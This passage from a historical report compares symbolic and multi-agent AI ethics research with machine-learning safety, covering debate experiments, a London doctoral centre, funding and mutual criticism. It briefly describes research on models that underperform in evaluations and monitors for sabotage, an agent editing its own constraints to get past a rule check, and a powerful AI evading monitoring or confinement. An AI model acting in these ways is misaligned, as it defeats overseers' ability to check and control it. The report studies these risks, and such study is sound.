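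In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate, and model judges 76 per cent, compared with 48. These judges also had some protection from lies, because a tool marked which quotations came from the story. The same year, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate consistently beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. But when no text was hidden from the judge, debate was not reliably better than letting the judge answer alone.

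Two studies from 2025 tested debate under harder conditions. Salman Rahman and colleagues chose human judges who already had strong views about COVID-19. Debate made them about 10 percentage points more accurate on disputed claims than consultancy did, and it helped judges with mainstream beliefs more than sceptics. Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how well oversight works as the gap in ability between overseer and system grows. They measured ability in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91 per cent. They estimated that overseers would succeed in 51.7 per cent of debates against a system 400 points stronger, compared with less than 14 per cent in their other three games. Even the debate figure is too low to rely on for a dangerous system.

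These models were much weaker than the best of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The experiments also mostly measure whether a debate informs the judge, not whether training by debate makes a model honest. A 2025 safety case sketch by Marie Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, treats honesty as a separate claim to prove. The sketch covers an AI research agent inside a company and requires evidence that the agent debates well, that debating well implies being mostly honest, that the agent will stay honest once in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors.

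### Who may lie, and who decides

| Design | Who supplies the arguments | Who judges | Assumption about honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry dialogue | The person and the machine together | A formal rule applied to the record | Both are honest and leave nothing out |
| Jiminy adviser | Stakeholders, through norms written in advance | A formal rule, then the adviser's priorities | Stakeholders supply the norms they really hold |
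| Alcaraz's taxi | Models of the stakeholders | A formal rule, during training only | The models and the reported facts are accurate |
| Debate | Two trained models | A person, or a model in that role | Either may lie, but the honest side can expose it |

Debate makes the more suitable assumption for a system whose motives nobody can inspect, but it relies on a human judge, who can be flattered or worn down and may forget an unanswered objection. A formal rule avoids these problems but can only process what someone has put into its language, whereas a person can follow an argument that no designer foresaw. A formal record could help the human judge by showing which objections a debater has dropped, though it would not help against a false premise that sounds true.

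Researchers in the two fields have made little use of each other's work. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues cite Bostrom, Russell and the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but not *AI safety via debate*, which had appeared six years earlier. Liao and colleagues don't cite it in *Building Jiminy Cricket* either. Irving, Christiano and Amodei built on complexity theory and on programs that learn games by playing against themselves, rather than on Dung's theory.

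The two holiday examples show what each side could have learned from the other. In the inquiry, the user cares about labour practices and can object to Dubai because of them. In the debate, the user only judges, so labour practices come up only if one of the machines expects to win by mentioning them. But the debate has a second machine with a reason to mention the abuses in Miami.

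## Doctoral centres and research money

Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli, first author of the 2024 paper on inquiry dialogues, was then a doctoral student at a London centre that trains researchers in symbolic AI with British government money. Irving, Christiano and Amodei worked for OpenAI, which trains large models, when they proposed debate. Research councils, universities and armed forces have funded much of the symbolic and multi-agent work. Philanthropists and AI companies funded most of the growth of machine-learning safety, and governments became major funders only later.

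### A centre built around symbolic AI

In February 2019, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, announced 16 doctoral training centres in AI, each of which recruits a yearly cohort of PhD students to work on one theme. King's College London leads the centre for Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence (the STAI CDT), with Imperial College London as its partner. In *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019), King's promised five intakes and about 65 students.

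The £100 million covered all 16 centres, so an equal share would be £6.25 million, or about £0.8 million for each of the eight years from the first students' arrival to the end of the last cohort's four-year course. A second estimate gives nearly the same total. *UK names 14 AI doctoral training centres in £370 million PhD plan* (Times Higher Education, 2019) reports that the programme would create 1,000 places, which works out at £100,000 of government money per student, or £6.5 million for 65 students.

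Companies were to add £78 million across the programme and universities £23 million. The STAI CDT's proportional share of the industry money would have been about £5 million, but the centre reports commitments of "£1m+". This gap does not necessarily mean that companies had little interest in symbolic AI, because the national total may include equipment and staff time as well as cash.

The centre advertised for students on mailing lists for researchers in software agents and knowledge representation, so its calls went first to people who already knew the symbolic tradition. Both STAI CDT (2019) and Toni (2020), in *At least 12 PhD studentships available*, promised at least 12 places a year. Profiles on the centre's website show 11 students in the first intake. STAI CDT's *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its Second Cohort* (2020) reports 11 in the next, and the website shows ten for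 2021. STAI CDT's *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fourth cohort* (2022) reports 14, and its *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fifth cohort* (2023) reports 20. The total is 66, almost exactly the number originally planned, although the profiles may leave out people who withdrew.

STAI CDT's *People* names Michael Luck as the founding director. Luck co-wrote the 2004 account of how an agent decides whether to join a society and accept its norms. The other founders included Alessio Lomuscio, who works on formal verification, and Francesca Toni, who works on argumentation. The advisory board has nine members, mostly from universities and public bodies, and none from a company that trains large models.

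Students do their own research and take courses together. STAI CDT's *PhD programme* lists training in symbolic techniques, responsible innovation, philosophy and ethics, public engagement and entrepreneurship, along with a group project and a hackathon. Industrial partners helped design the programme, and they set problems, sponsor projects and offer placements, which gives them some influence over what students work on.

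### From "model-based" to "symbolic"

The centre's founders argued that an explicit model gives people a language for describing and reasoning about a system. People can verify such a model, and solutions based on it can be "guaranteed as safe and correct". The model can also supply explanations that users understand, which helps them trust and work with the system.

At first the centre called these techniques "model-based". It used the phrase in the 2019 announcement and in King's College London's leaflet *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI*, from the end of that year. By October 2020, Toni's call for applicants referred to "symbolic AI". The centre's website now makes the same argument in almost the same words, with "symbolic" in place of "model-based". None of these documents explains the change. One likely reason is that machine-learning researchers use "model" for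 a trained network, and "model-based" for a reinforcement learner that predicts the effects of its actions, often with a model it has learned. The old label could also have described the systems whose opacity worried the founders.

The centre also made a more important change, to its definition of trust. Under the leaflet's definition, a system is trusted if the average user can have confidence in it. A chatbot that flatters its users into believing its mistakes would meet that definition. The later version requires "well-placed confidence", so the system must also deserve the trust.

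As with Ethan's verified choices, the promised guarantees cover only the model and what follows from it. The argument also has little bearing on systems without an explicit model, which by 2019 were the ones that worried most people. The leaflet itself names self-driving cars and image recognition as areas where AI may be unsafe. Students could build symbolic systems or apply symbolic techniques to trained ones, and many chose the second.

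### What the students worked on

In the first cohort, Jazon Szabo and Alex Jackson chose value alignment. STAI CDT's *Jazon Szabo* describes a project on agents that reason about values as people do, in systems where norms control the agents' behaviour. Szabo came to the subject through an undergraduate project in machine ethics. Jackson started from the fact that people are inconsistent about their values. Others in the cohort studied neural networks from the beginning. STAI CDT lists Patrick Henriksen's project on verifying neural networks, Sophia Kalanovska's on explaining their decisions with logical rules, and Henrik Åslund's on using verification to tell safe from unsafe exploration in reinforcement learning.

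Six of the ten students STAI CDT lists for 2021 were working on machine-learning systems or the data behind them. Madeleine Waller, for example, used computational argumentation to explain bias in training data, and Luke Thorburn used voting theory to bring recommendation systems closer to what society wants. Bezou-Vrakatseli was studying argument schemes in philosophical debates. These profiles are short statements of intent, so they are better evidence of what students planned than of what they achieved.

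Shielding shows how the older methods carried over. A separate program checks each action a reinforcement learner proposes against a safety rule written in logic, and replaces the action if it could lead to a violation. The shield plays the same role as the governor did for a buyer in the Barcelona fish auction, and it has the same weakness, because it blocks only what its rule describes. Alexander Goodall presented a version of shielding at a European AI conference in 2023, according to STAI CDT, and Omar Adalat, who joined later, is using temporal logic for the same purpose.

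Nandi Schoots, a student at the centre, tested its premise in a paper presented at an AI safety workshop in February 2021. The paper compares inductive logic programming, the method behind MedEthEx, with deep learning on safety properties such as how easily people can specify, verify and edit what the program learns. Inductive logic programming did well, but mainly on the kinds of problem it already suited. This is a difficulty for the centre's rationale, because the safer method can't yet do most of what people want from AI.

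### Ward, MacDermott and the traffic between the fields

Two of the centre's students, Francis Rhys Ward and Matt MacDermott, have published mainly in machine-learning safety. Ward joined in 2020, and his STAI CDT profile lists interests in reward learning, game theory and "symbolic approaches to AI". *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a 2023 paper he wrote with Francesco Belardinelli and Toni, two of the centre's directors, and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, combines these interests. It defines deception precisely enough for the definition to be applied to a trained model.

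Suppose a sales program tells a buyer that a car's brakes are sound. On this definition, the program deceives the buyer if the brakes are faulty, the program doesn't believe they are sound, and it intentionally causes the buyer to believe they are. The paper tests belief through behaviour. A program believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would act differently if it had observed that the statement is false. To test intention, the paper supposes that the buyer would believe the brakes are sound whatever the program did. If the program would then have been willing to drop its claim, it made the claim partly to produce that belief. These tests don't require reading the program's parameters, but they do require knowing how it would behave in situations that didn't occur.

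MacDermott joined in 2021 to work on safe reinforcement learning. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which MacDermott wrote in 2024 with Belardinelli, Everitt and James Fox, asks how far a goal explains what a system does. For a single choice among k options, the measure is

$$\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(a)-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{k}\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(a)\propto e^{\beta U(a)}$$

where a is the option the system picks, U(a) is how well that option serves the supposed goal, and β is how strongly the prediction favours better options. The formula compares the best prediction based on the goal with a random guess. If there are two options and the system always picks the better one, it scores 1 bit. If it does so 90 per cent of the time it scores about 0.53, and if it picks at random it scores 0. A high score means only that the goal predicts the behaviour, so a thermostat can get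 one too.

Both papers begin by precisely defining a word that people use loosely, as Dignum and Bench-Capon did. They apply these definitions to trained agents and address the risk that such agents might mislead people or pursue goals of their own. Ward's later work is more experimental. Ward lists papers on language models that deliberately underperform in evaluations (2024), ways to reveal their hidden abilities (2025) and monitors designed to detect sabotage (2026). According to *Francis Rhys Ward (Rhys)*, a profile published by MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, Ward is now research director of Arrow, a London nonprofit, and has worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research and LawZero. LawZero is Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, and MacDermott co-authored Bengio's 2025 proposal for a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it.

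Ward and MacDermott were both interested in alignment before they joined the centre, rather than coming to it from symbolic AI. Ward began working on the risks of human-level AI in 2019, a year before joining. Future of Life Institute's *Francis Rhys Ward* gives AI's effect on the long-term future of humanity as his reason for working on it. MacDermott told STAI CDT that part of the attraction was a community "centred around the subfield I'm interested in". They seem to have used a symbolic AI centre to enter a field that had few doctoral programmes of its own, and the centre gave them supervisors who knew logic and game theory.

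Such students also brought the two communities together at workshops. In November 2022, Ward, MacDermott and four others organised a workshop on guarantees that AI is safe, for young researchers mostly from London universities. It had 39 posters, according to STAI CDT's *Safe and Trustworthy AI Workshop 2022* (2022). The next year's workshop took place at an international conference on logic programming. The programme included a talk on how attackers can fool large neural networks and a discussion of relations between AI ethics researchers and those who worry about catastrophe, according to STAI CDT's *2023 Workshop on Safe and Trustworthy AI (STAI 23)* (2023). David Krueger, a machine-learning safety researcher, was one of the speakers.

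At least one researcher has moved in the other direction. Joar Skalse, second author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was a member of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and received a doctorate from the university in 2025. According to the King's College London page *Joar Skalse*, Skalse then co-founded a company and is now a postdoctoral researcher in "technical AI safety" in the King's department that houses the STAI CDT. These few careers can't establish a trend, but they suggest that researchers move between the two fields more readily than they cite work across them.

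### After the last intake

UKRI had paid for five cohorts, so in 2023 the centre needed a new grant. Elizabeth Black, who had succeeded Luck as director, led a bid for a centre in "Safe, Trusted and Responsible" AI. It was one of 32 outline proposals that reached the second stage (UKRI, 2023). Black's team still argued that symbolic AI is particularly well suited to safety and trust, because it gives people and machines a shared vocabulary and makes verification easier. But they now called it complementary to data-driven AI, and promised graduates who knew both and could combine them.

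The bid failed. In November 2023, on the eve of the first international AI Safety Summit, UKRI announced 12 winners that would share £117 million, with a further £110 million from partners in cash or in kind. Most bids lost (20 of the 32), and UKRI didn't say why, so the result isn't evidence that it had turned against symbolic AI. One winner, the University of Lincoln's centre for AI in farming and food, has strong roots in multi-agent research. Its leaders, Simon Parsons and Elizabeth Sklar, have both worked on argumentation between agents. Their proposal includes "neuro-symbolic" models, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, to make farming software understandable. But they present the work as AI for agriculture, and a student who wanted to study norms or values would have to find a farming problem that involved them.

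King's College London later started a smaller programme under the name it had used in the bid. King's says the supervisors come from three of its own departments, in informatics, digital humanities and law, and that topics range from certifying the safety of AI to its effects on work. It no longer describes symbolic AI as the programme's method.

The older centre is still running because the students who arrived in 2023 have four-year places. It also has affiliated students funded from other sources, whom it calls "aligned". The research of the aligned students who have arrived since the last funded intake looks quite different from the founders' plan. STAI CDT lists Nathalie Kirch, who studies the inner workings of language models, and Israel Mason-Williams, who studies those of neural networks in general. Katharine Sparks combines language models with knowledge graphs, which store facts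 as explicit links between things. Basak Kocaoglu is applying a symbolic method to specification gaming, one of the oldest problems in machine-learning safety, by building a logical framework for the loopholes that lead to it.

### Other doctoral programmes

| Programme | Funding | Period | Per year | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAI CDT, London | about £6.25 million (average share) | 2019–2027 | £0.8 million | Symbolic AI |
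| Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI, Bath | about £6.25 million (average share) | 2019–2027 | £0.8 million | AI with engineering, social science and policy |
| Safe AI Systems (SAINTS), York | £8.05 million | 2024–2032 | £0.9 million | Safety engineering |
| Hybrid Intelligence Centre, Netherlands | €19 million | from 2020, ten years | €1.9 million | Teams of people and machines |
| WASP-HS, Sweden | SEK 660 million | 2019–2028 | SEK 66 million | Humanities and social sciences |

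The Bath centre began in the same round as the STAI CDT in London and was about the same size. The University of Bath (2019) planned for at least 60 students, including people from engineering, social science and policy as well as AI. Bath chose a set of qualities that AI should have but did not specify a technique, whereas the London centre chose a family of techniques. This made Bath less vulnerable when the technology changed, but its graduates have less of a common method to use in other fields.

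York's centre is the closest thing to a successor in the 2023 round. University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* calls it Britain's first multidisciplinary PhD programme devoted solely to AI safety. The centre plans to train 60 researchers, and the university records an award of £8,050,129, or about £134,000 per student. Its subject is "lifelong assurance", which means showing that a system stays safe as it and its surroundings change. The bid's example is a cancer-screening service that must adapt to new medical knowledge and different regions without endangering patients or treating some groups worse than others. The team's approach comes from safety engineering, in which people build a documented case that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use. Such a case can include proofs, tests and rules for staff,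 so it can cover trained systems that nobody can fully verify.

The Dutch and Swedish programmes kept closer ties to people from multi-agent research. The Hybrid Intelligence Centre is a consortium of six Dutch universities, funded for ten years by the education ministry. Frank van Harmelen, an expert on knowledge representation, leads it with colleagues including Catholijn Jonker, one of the four designers of the deliberative normative agent. The centre aims to have AI work with people and extend their abilities, and its researchers combine explicit knowledge with machine learning. In Sweden, the private Wallenberg foundations fund WASP-HS, a programme on the consequences of AI for people and society. Its first director was Virginia Dignum, who had worked on norms and organisations in multi-agent systems. WASP-HS plans to have at most 70 doctoral students, not many more than the London centre,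 but its roughly £5 million a year also pays for professors and research groups.

None of these programmes assigned students to align the most capable AI models. Their funders asked for trained people, links with employers and benefits to society, which all favour existing applications. These requirements probably steered students towards robots, recruitment software and medical AI rather than hypothetical future systems. But researchers also wrote the bids, so the topics partly reflect what they already wanted to study.

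### A navy and a research agency

Outside the doctoral centres, machine ethics has depended on project grants. The largest well-known one came from the US Office of Naval Research, which in 2014 awarded $7.5 million over five years to a team led by Matthias Scheutz of Tufts, with researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Brown, Yale and Georgetown. The Navy wanted to know how a robot could acquire moral competence. In the team's main example, a robot carrying urgently needed medicine to a field hospital finds a marine with a broken leg. It has to decide whether to stop, and then whether it may cause him great pain to prevent fatal bleeding.

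Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer proposed to handle such cases in two stages. Every decision would pass through a quick ethical check, and difficult ones would trigger slower reasoning in a richer logic. The military purpose suited this approach, because armed forces already have written rules of engagement for a program to represent. The problem of a machine with unsuitable goals received less attention, since commanders would give the robot its mission.

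France's National Research Agency funded EthicAA, a project on the ethics of autonomous agents, under its 2013 call. In *Models for ethical autonomous agents*, Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017) set a more ambitious requirement than most machine ethicists had. An agent should be able to represent its own ethics, justify its decisions, judge whether other agents live up to their own ethics, and weigh its principles against those of the group. The project's test cases include an unmanned aircraft in a conflict, a personal assistant that lies, and two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one.

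Boissier and colleagues separated a theory of the good, which labels actions such as stealing right or wrong in general, from a theory of the right, which decides what is acceptable in the circumstances. A starving orphan who takes an apple does something bad by the first theory but acceptable by the second. They also drew on psychological research about blame, according to which people notice that someone has broken a norm, ask who caused it and whether it was deliberate, and then consider the reasons. Nine years later, Slavkovik and colleagues proposed a scheme for sorting disobedient agents by motive that follows much the same steps.

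The report reviews formal verification, belief-desire-intention agents and argumentation, so one grant supported people from most of the symbolic traditions. Boissier and colleagues took this approach because agents need to judge one another, but they left organisations and interactions between agents for further work. Projects of a few years often model single agents and postpone work on societies of agents.

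### Philanthropists and laboratories

The first large round of grants for AI safety included both communities. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, provided $1.2 million of that sum. The institute asked for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", a description broad enough to cover the work of almost all the researchers discussed in this report.

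Stuart Russell received about $343,000 for work on value alignment. Francesca Rossi, an expert on preferences and collective decisions, received $275,000 for a project on ethical principles in groups of people and machines. Vincent Conitzer, who works on game theory and multi-agent systems, received $200,000 for building ethics into AI. Wendell Wallach, a co-author of *Why Machine Ethics?*, received $180,000, and Michael Wooldridge received $125,000 for a code of ethics for AI researchers. The last four grants came to $780,000, or about a tenth of the money.

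Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was interested in risks from advanced AI and became the field's most important private funder. In 2016 it gave about $5.6 million over five years to Russell's new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. That was $1.1 million a year, comparable to what UKRI would later spend on the STAI CDT. In 2017 it pledged $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, which was about ten times as much per year as it gave the Berkeley centre. In early 2025 it invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research, most of it on language models.

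| Funder and recipient | Sum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Naval Research, five universities | $7.5 million | five years from 2014 | $1.5 million |
| Open Philanthropy, Center for Human-Compatible AI | $5.6 million | five years from 2016 | $1.1 million |
| Open Philanthropy, OpenAI | $30 million | three years from 2017 | $10 million |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million | about four years from 2024 | about £15 million |

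The laboratories' own spending is harder to tabulate, because much of it goes on salaries and computing that they don't report separately. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to its "superalignment" team, which was to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. The team broke up in May 2024 after its leaders resigned, so the promise is a poor measure of what OpenAI spent, though it does show the scale on which a laboratory could plan. At the end of 2023 OpenAI also offered $10 million in outside grants, including one-year fellowships of $150,000 for graduate students, half for living costs and half for computing and research. Toni's advertisement three years earlier had offered around £17,000 a year for living costs.

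Money on this scale probably affected what young researchers chose to study, but the documents don't prove it, and Ward and MacDermott gave intellectual reasons for their choices. Its effect on what researchers could do after a doctorate is more certain. Someone who had studied deception in trained agents could apply to several laboratories and nonprofits that worked only on that subject, while a graduate who had studied norm revision in open systems would mostly have looked for a university post.

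### Public money for AI safety since 2023

The British government has narrowed this gap through the AI Security Institute (AISI), which it set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. AISI spends most of its money on its own staff, who test companies' models, but it also gives grants. Its first grant programme, announced in May 2024 with a budget of £8.5 million, concerned "systemic" safety, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. According to AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024), AISI shares responsibility for the scheme with EPSRC, the part of UKRI that also funds the doctoral centres.

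This brought some multi-agent research back under a new name. Yali Du, a supervisor at the STAI CDT, won one of the first 20 grants, for a study of how language-model assistants cooperate, and hired the centre's student Richard Willis. In STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025), Willis gives the example of an assistant booking a doctor's appointment, which could take the earliest slot for its user or leave it for someone who may be more ill. Companies that compete for customers have a reason to build assistants that always take the earliest slot. The project's main product is meant to be a set of tests that developers can run on their own models. Willis's doctoral work, some of it with Luck, was about incentives for cooperation in general, and at times felt "removed from practical applications". The research question hardly changed, but the new project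 became an evaluation of language models because the funder was interested in deployed systems.

AISI's second programme, the Alignment Project, is closer to machine-learning safety. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had about £27 million, including money from OpenAI, and had chosen about 60 projects. Irving is now AISI's chief scientist, and the programme's research agenda reflects the work on debate. The agenda includes complexity theory, game theory and economics as well as experiments on models. A specialist in multi-agent systems could apply under several of these headings, though the agenda is about aligning trained models.

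Other public money has gone to responsible AI more broadly. UKRI spent £33 million on a programme for trustworthy autonomous systems, and STAI CDT's *Safe and Trusted AI Summer School* (2025) mentions £31 million for Responsible AI UK, a national consortium. King's College London based its part of the consortium in arts and humanities and emphasised how people live with technology. So a large university can now draw on separate public funds for symbolic AI, responsible AI and AI safety, with different staff applying for each.

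### Who could use large models

The studentships Toni advertised included an allowance for research materials, training and conferences. Such an allowance can pay for a few months of rented processors, but not for training a large language model, which by 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars. The most capable models also belonged to companies that kept their parameters private. Students at the STAI CDT couldn't look inside these models or change how companies trained them, but they could test them from outside. Shahin Honarvar, for example, built a set of programming problems that vary slightly from one another, to see whether language models that solve one version also solve the rest.

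Funders of machine-learning safety began to pay for researchers' computing. Applicants to Open Philanthropy's 2025 call could request money for computing and for the use of commercial models, and the Alignment Project offers computing alongside its grants. Anthropic advertised about $15,000 a month in computing for each fellow in its programme for new safety researchers. Nine months of that would cost roughly as much as the £100,000 the government provided for a whole doctorate at one of the 2019 centres.

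There were no large language models before about 2018, so lack of access to them can't explain why symbolic researchers worked as they did until then. Dung's arguments and BOID's rules could be worked out by hand or on an ordinary computer. Access probably mattered afterwards, when someone with a theory of norms might have wanted to train a capable model on it but had no means of doing so. Models with downloadable parameters have since removed part of the obstacle. Kirch and Mason-Williams can study the insides of real networks at a university, which would have been much harder for the students who arrived in 2019.

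## What each community assumed and how they criticised each other

Funding and access to models influenced what each community could study, but their members also disagreed about where values come from, what counts as evidence and how powerful machines would become. From 2009, some members directly criticised the other community's assumptions.

### Five differences

Machine ethicists have mostly taken values from moral philosophy, as the Andersons did when they borrowed duties from a textbook of medical ethics. Vishwanath and Slavkovik contrast this with AI alignment, whose researchers tend to draw on political philosophy and social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences. Because people disagree about morality, these researchers look for a fair way to choose principles rather than the correct moral theory. Vishwanath and Slavkovik are too generous when they describe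 reinforcement learning from human feedback as collecting an "overlapping consensus", the philosopher John Rawls's term for principles that people with different outlooks can each accept for their own reasons. A reward model pools its raters' choices, so an answer that 60 per cent of them prefer gets the higher score even if the other 40 per cent find it offensive.

Safety researchers have also considered ideal preferences. In *Coherent extrapolated volition*, Tarleton (2010) defends a 2004 proposal by Yudkowsky that designers build a system to discover what goals people would, on reflection, want it to have, instead of programming in a moral theory.

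Symbolic and safety researchers now disagree over whether a machine's values should be written rules or learned rewards, but they didn't always. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a chapter published by MIRI, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) concluded that the design of a machine's goals "must be explicit to be safe", and cited work on deontic logic in support. They set reinforcement learners aside, partly because such an agent might take control of its own reward. These two safety writers therefore wanted roughly what symbolic researchers were trying to build.

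The communities also relied on different kinds of evidence. Dennis and colleagues proved theorems about a program's choices, and the Andersons compared a program's answers with those of ethicists. Muehlhauser and Helm relied on thought experiments and psychology. In one study they cite, men picked the more attractive of two women in photographs, and the experimenters then sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Very few noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. If people know their own preferences this poorly, asking them what a machine should value is risky, but so is inferring their values from their choices. Safety researchers later turned to experiments on trained models, such as the tests of debate.

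The sharpest disagreement was about how capable machines would be. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) wrote in *Machine ethics and superintelligence* that machine ethicists typically have in mind agents with more autonomy than current ones but less than humans, which people design step by step and which work within human society. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) wrote about machines at or above the human level in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. The AI researcher Walsh (2017) objected to waiting for such machines in a set of slides titled *Value Alignment NOW!* Walsh gave the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, and considered it already misaligned with society's values on racial discrimination.

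Researchers on norms study societies of agents, whereas Muehlhauser and Helm consider a single AI "for simplicity" and leave aside competition between several AIs for lack of space. Most machine ethicists also worked on single agents, so the symbolic side was divided on this point.

| | Symbolic and multi-agent research | Machine-learning safety |
|---|---|---|
| Source of values | MedEthEx: duties and verdicts from ethicists | Tarleton: the goals people would want on reflection |
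| Form in the machine | BOID: rules in a fixed order of priority | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: a reward function that the machine has to learn |
| Evidence | Dennis and colleagues: proofs about a program | Muehlhauser and Helm: thought experiments and psychology |
| Expected capability | Walsh: systems already in use | Yampolskiy and Fox: human level and above |
| Unit | Shoham and Tennenholtz: a society of agents | Muehlhauser and Helm: one AI |

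### Would rules hold a machine more powerful than people?

Shulman and colleagues accept that machine ethicists' assumptions suit the near future, and argue only that those assumptions may fail for machines with abilities at or above human level. Their argument is sound, because an overseer can adjust a reminder robot that bothers a patient too often, but designers can't rely on adjusting a system that is able to resist them.

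In a companion paper, *Which consequentialism?*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) examined theories like the one behind JEREMY, the Andersons' program for maximising pleasure, and pointed out that they have many "free variables" on which people's intuitions conflict. One example is whether the machine should add up happiness or average it. Thirty people with one unit of happiness each have a higher total than ten people with two units each (30 against 20), but a lower average. A machine that has only the theory can't hesitate, as human utilitarians can, when the theory recommends something monstrous. Shulman and colleagues advised machine ethicists to draw on moral psychology. The later growth of systems trained on surveys of moral opinion was a step in that direction, whether or not this paper prompted it.

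Muehlhauser and Helm went further and argued that no moral theory yet devised would be safe in a sufficiently powerful machine. They imagined a vastly powerful, literal-minded "Golem Genie" that will enforce whatever moral principles someone gives it, throughout the universe and forever. If told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat a single pleasant experience. If told to minimise suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. If told to satisfy people's desires, it might rewire their brains so that they want only to lie on the ground.

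They then present a dilemma about machines that follow rules. If the rules are separate from the machine's goals, the machine will treat them as obstacles and find ways round them, perhaps by deleting the code containing them. If the rules are part of its goals, someone has to define words such as "harm" and "human" precisely enough for a machine that interprets them literally.

Whether the machine would delete its rules depends on what it can do. Weld and Etzioni's planning program checks each action against its constraints and has no action that changes them. A more versatile agent that could edit its own settings could remove the constraint protecting files. That edit would pass the check because it deletes no files, and the agent's next plan could then delete any of them. The argument applies to an agent that can modify itself and foresee the result, but not to the simple planners that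 most machine ethicists had built. The difficulty of defining harm applies to both, and Dalrymple and colleagues still conceded it in 2024.

Muehlhauser and Helm also reject programs that learn principles from cases. Such a program may pick up a coincidental pattern, and a very powerful machine will create situations unlike any in its training. They quote a possibly apocryphal story about an army network that learned to spot tanks in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise shadows.

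They list the Andersons' work on Ross's duties among the approaches they had no room to examine, and invite readers to test these themselves. MedEthEx, the Andersons' program, fails the test. Its advice is reasonable because it chooses between only two actions. A machine that could generate its own actions would also need scores for deceiving the patient, sedating him or frightening his family, and nobody has supplied them. This supports the criticism, but it doesn't show that MedEthEx is bad at the job it was built for.

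The assumption that machines will take instructions literally no longer fits language models well. Current models usually interpret a vague request much as a person would, so they are unlikely to misread "make people happy" as a request for brain surgery. The problem now occurs in training as specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the objective as written but not as intended.

### Machine ethics as "a wrong approach"

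Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made the most hostile criticism. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, subtitled "Why machine ethics is a wrong approach", he called attempts to let machines make ethical decisions misguided. He wanted a new science of safety engineering instead, and challenged researchers to build systems that can prove they are safe even as they improve themselves.

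In the longer version, Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox complain that most papers on machine ethics only argue about which school of ethics to put into machines. This was unfair to those who had built working programs. Yampolskiy and Fox face the same question, because they want machines with "human-friendly values that they provably retain", and someone has to decide what those values are before anyone can prove that a machine has kept them. At about the same time, Dennis and colleagues were working on similar proofs for ethical robots, though on a far smaller scale.

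They have a better argument about testing. Passing a Moral Turing Test shows that a machine can predict people's answers to moral questions, not that it is motivated to act on them. This hardly matters for MedEthEx, which has no motives apart from the rule that produces its advice, but it matters a great deal for a trained model, because answering a question about theft and refraining from theft are different behaviours, and training may produce one without the other.

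Yampolskiy and Fox also come close to directly criticising the idea of governing machines through norms. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people needn't care much what robots want, as long as robots obey a law both sides accept. Yampolskiy and Fox reply that an AI far more powerful than humans could evade monitoring, resist punishment and do without anything people offered in return for good behaviour.

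This reply is decisive for a single AI that is stronger than the state, because fines and exclusion work only on agents that need something from the others. But Hanson imagined many robots that also used the law to keep the peace among themselves. If none of them can defeat all the rest, each may still have reason to fear punishment. The disagreement therefore depends on whether there will be one dominant machine or many of similar strength, and neither side had shown which to expect.

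Yampolskiy and Fox suggest temporarily confining a powerful AI and asking it only "safe questions". For example, a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each needing three years to develop and test, could ask the AI which to try first. Since people devised both cures, neither can be a trick, and a wrong answer would only waste three years. The procedure is sensible, but it gives up most uses of a superhuman machine, and Yampolskiy and Fox expect any confinement to fail eventually.

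Miles Brundage made a more moderate criticism in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014). He argued that machine ethics might make good behaviour more likely but couldn't guarantee it, given the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. That is true, though no training method offers a guarantee either. His more important point was that solving the technical problem wouldn't be enough to ensure good outcomes for society. For example, Vanderelst and Winfield turned a helpful robot aggressive by changing one line of code. Even if the robot's maker did everything right, someone else could still make that change.

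Later writers answered these criticisms mostly by narrowing the claims of machine ethics. In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues found good initial reasons to pursue the field but also risks that its researchers need to manage. Their position is reasonable for machines with limited powers, but it does not explain how to control a machine that could rewrite its own rules.

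### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

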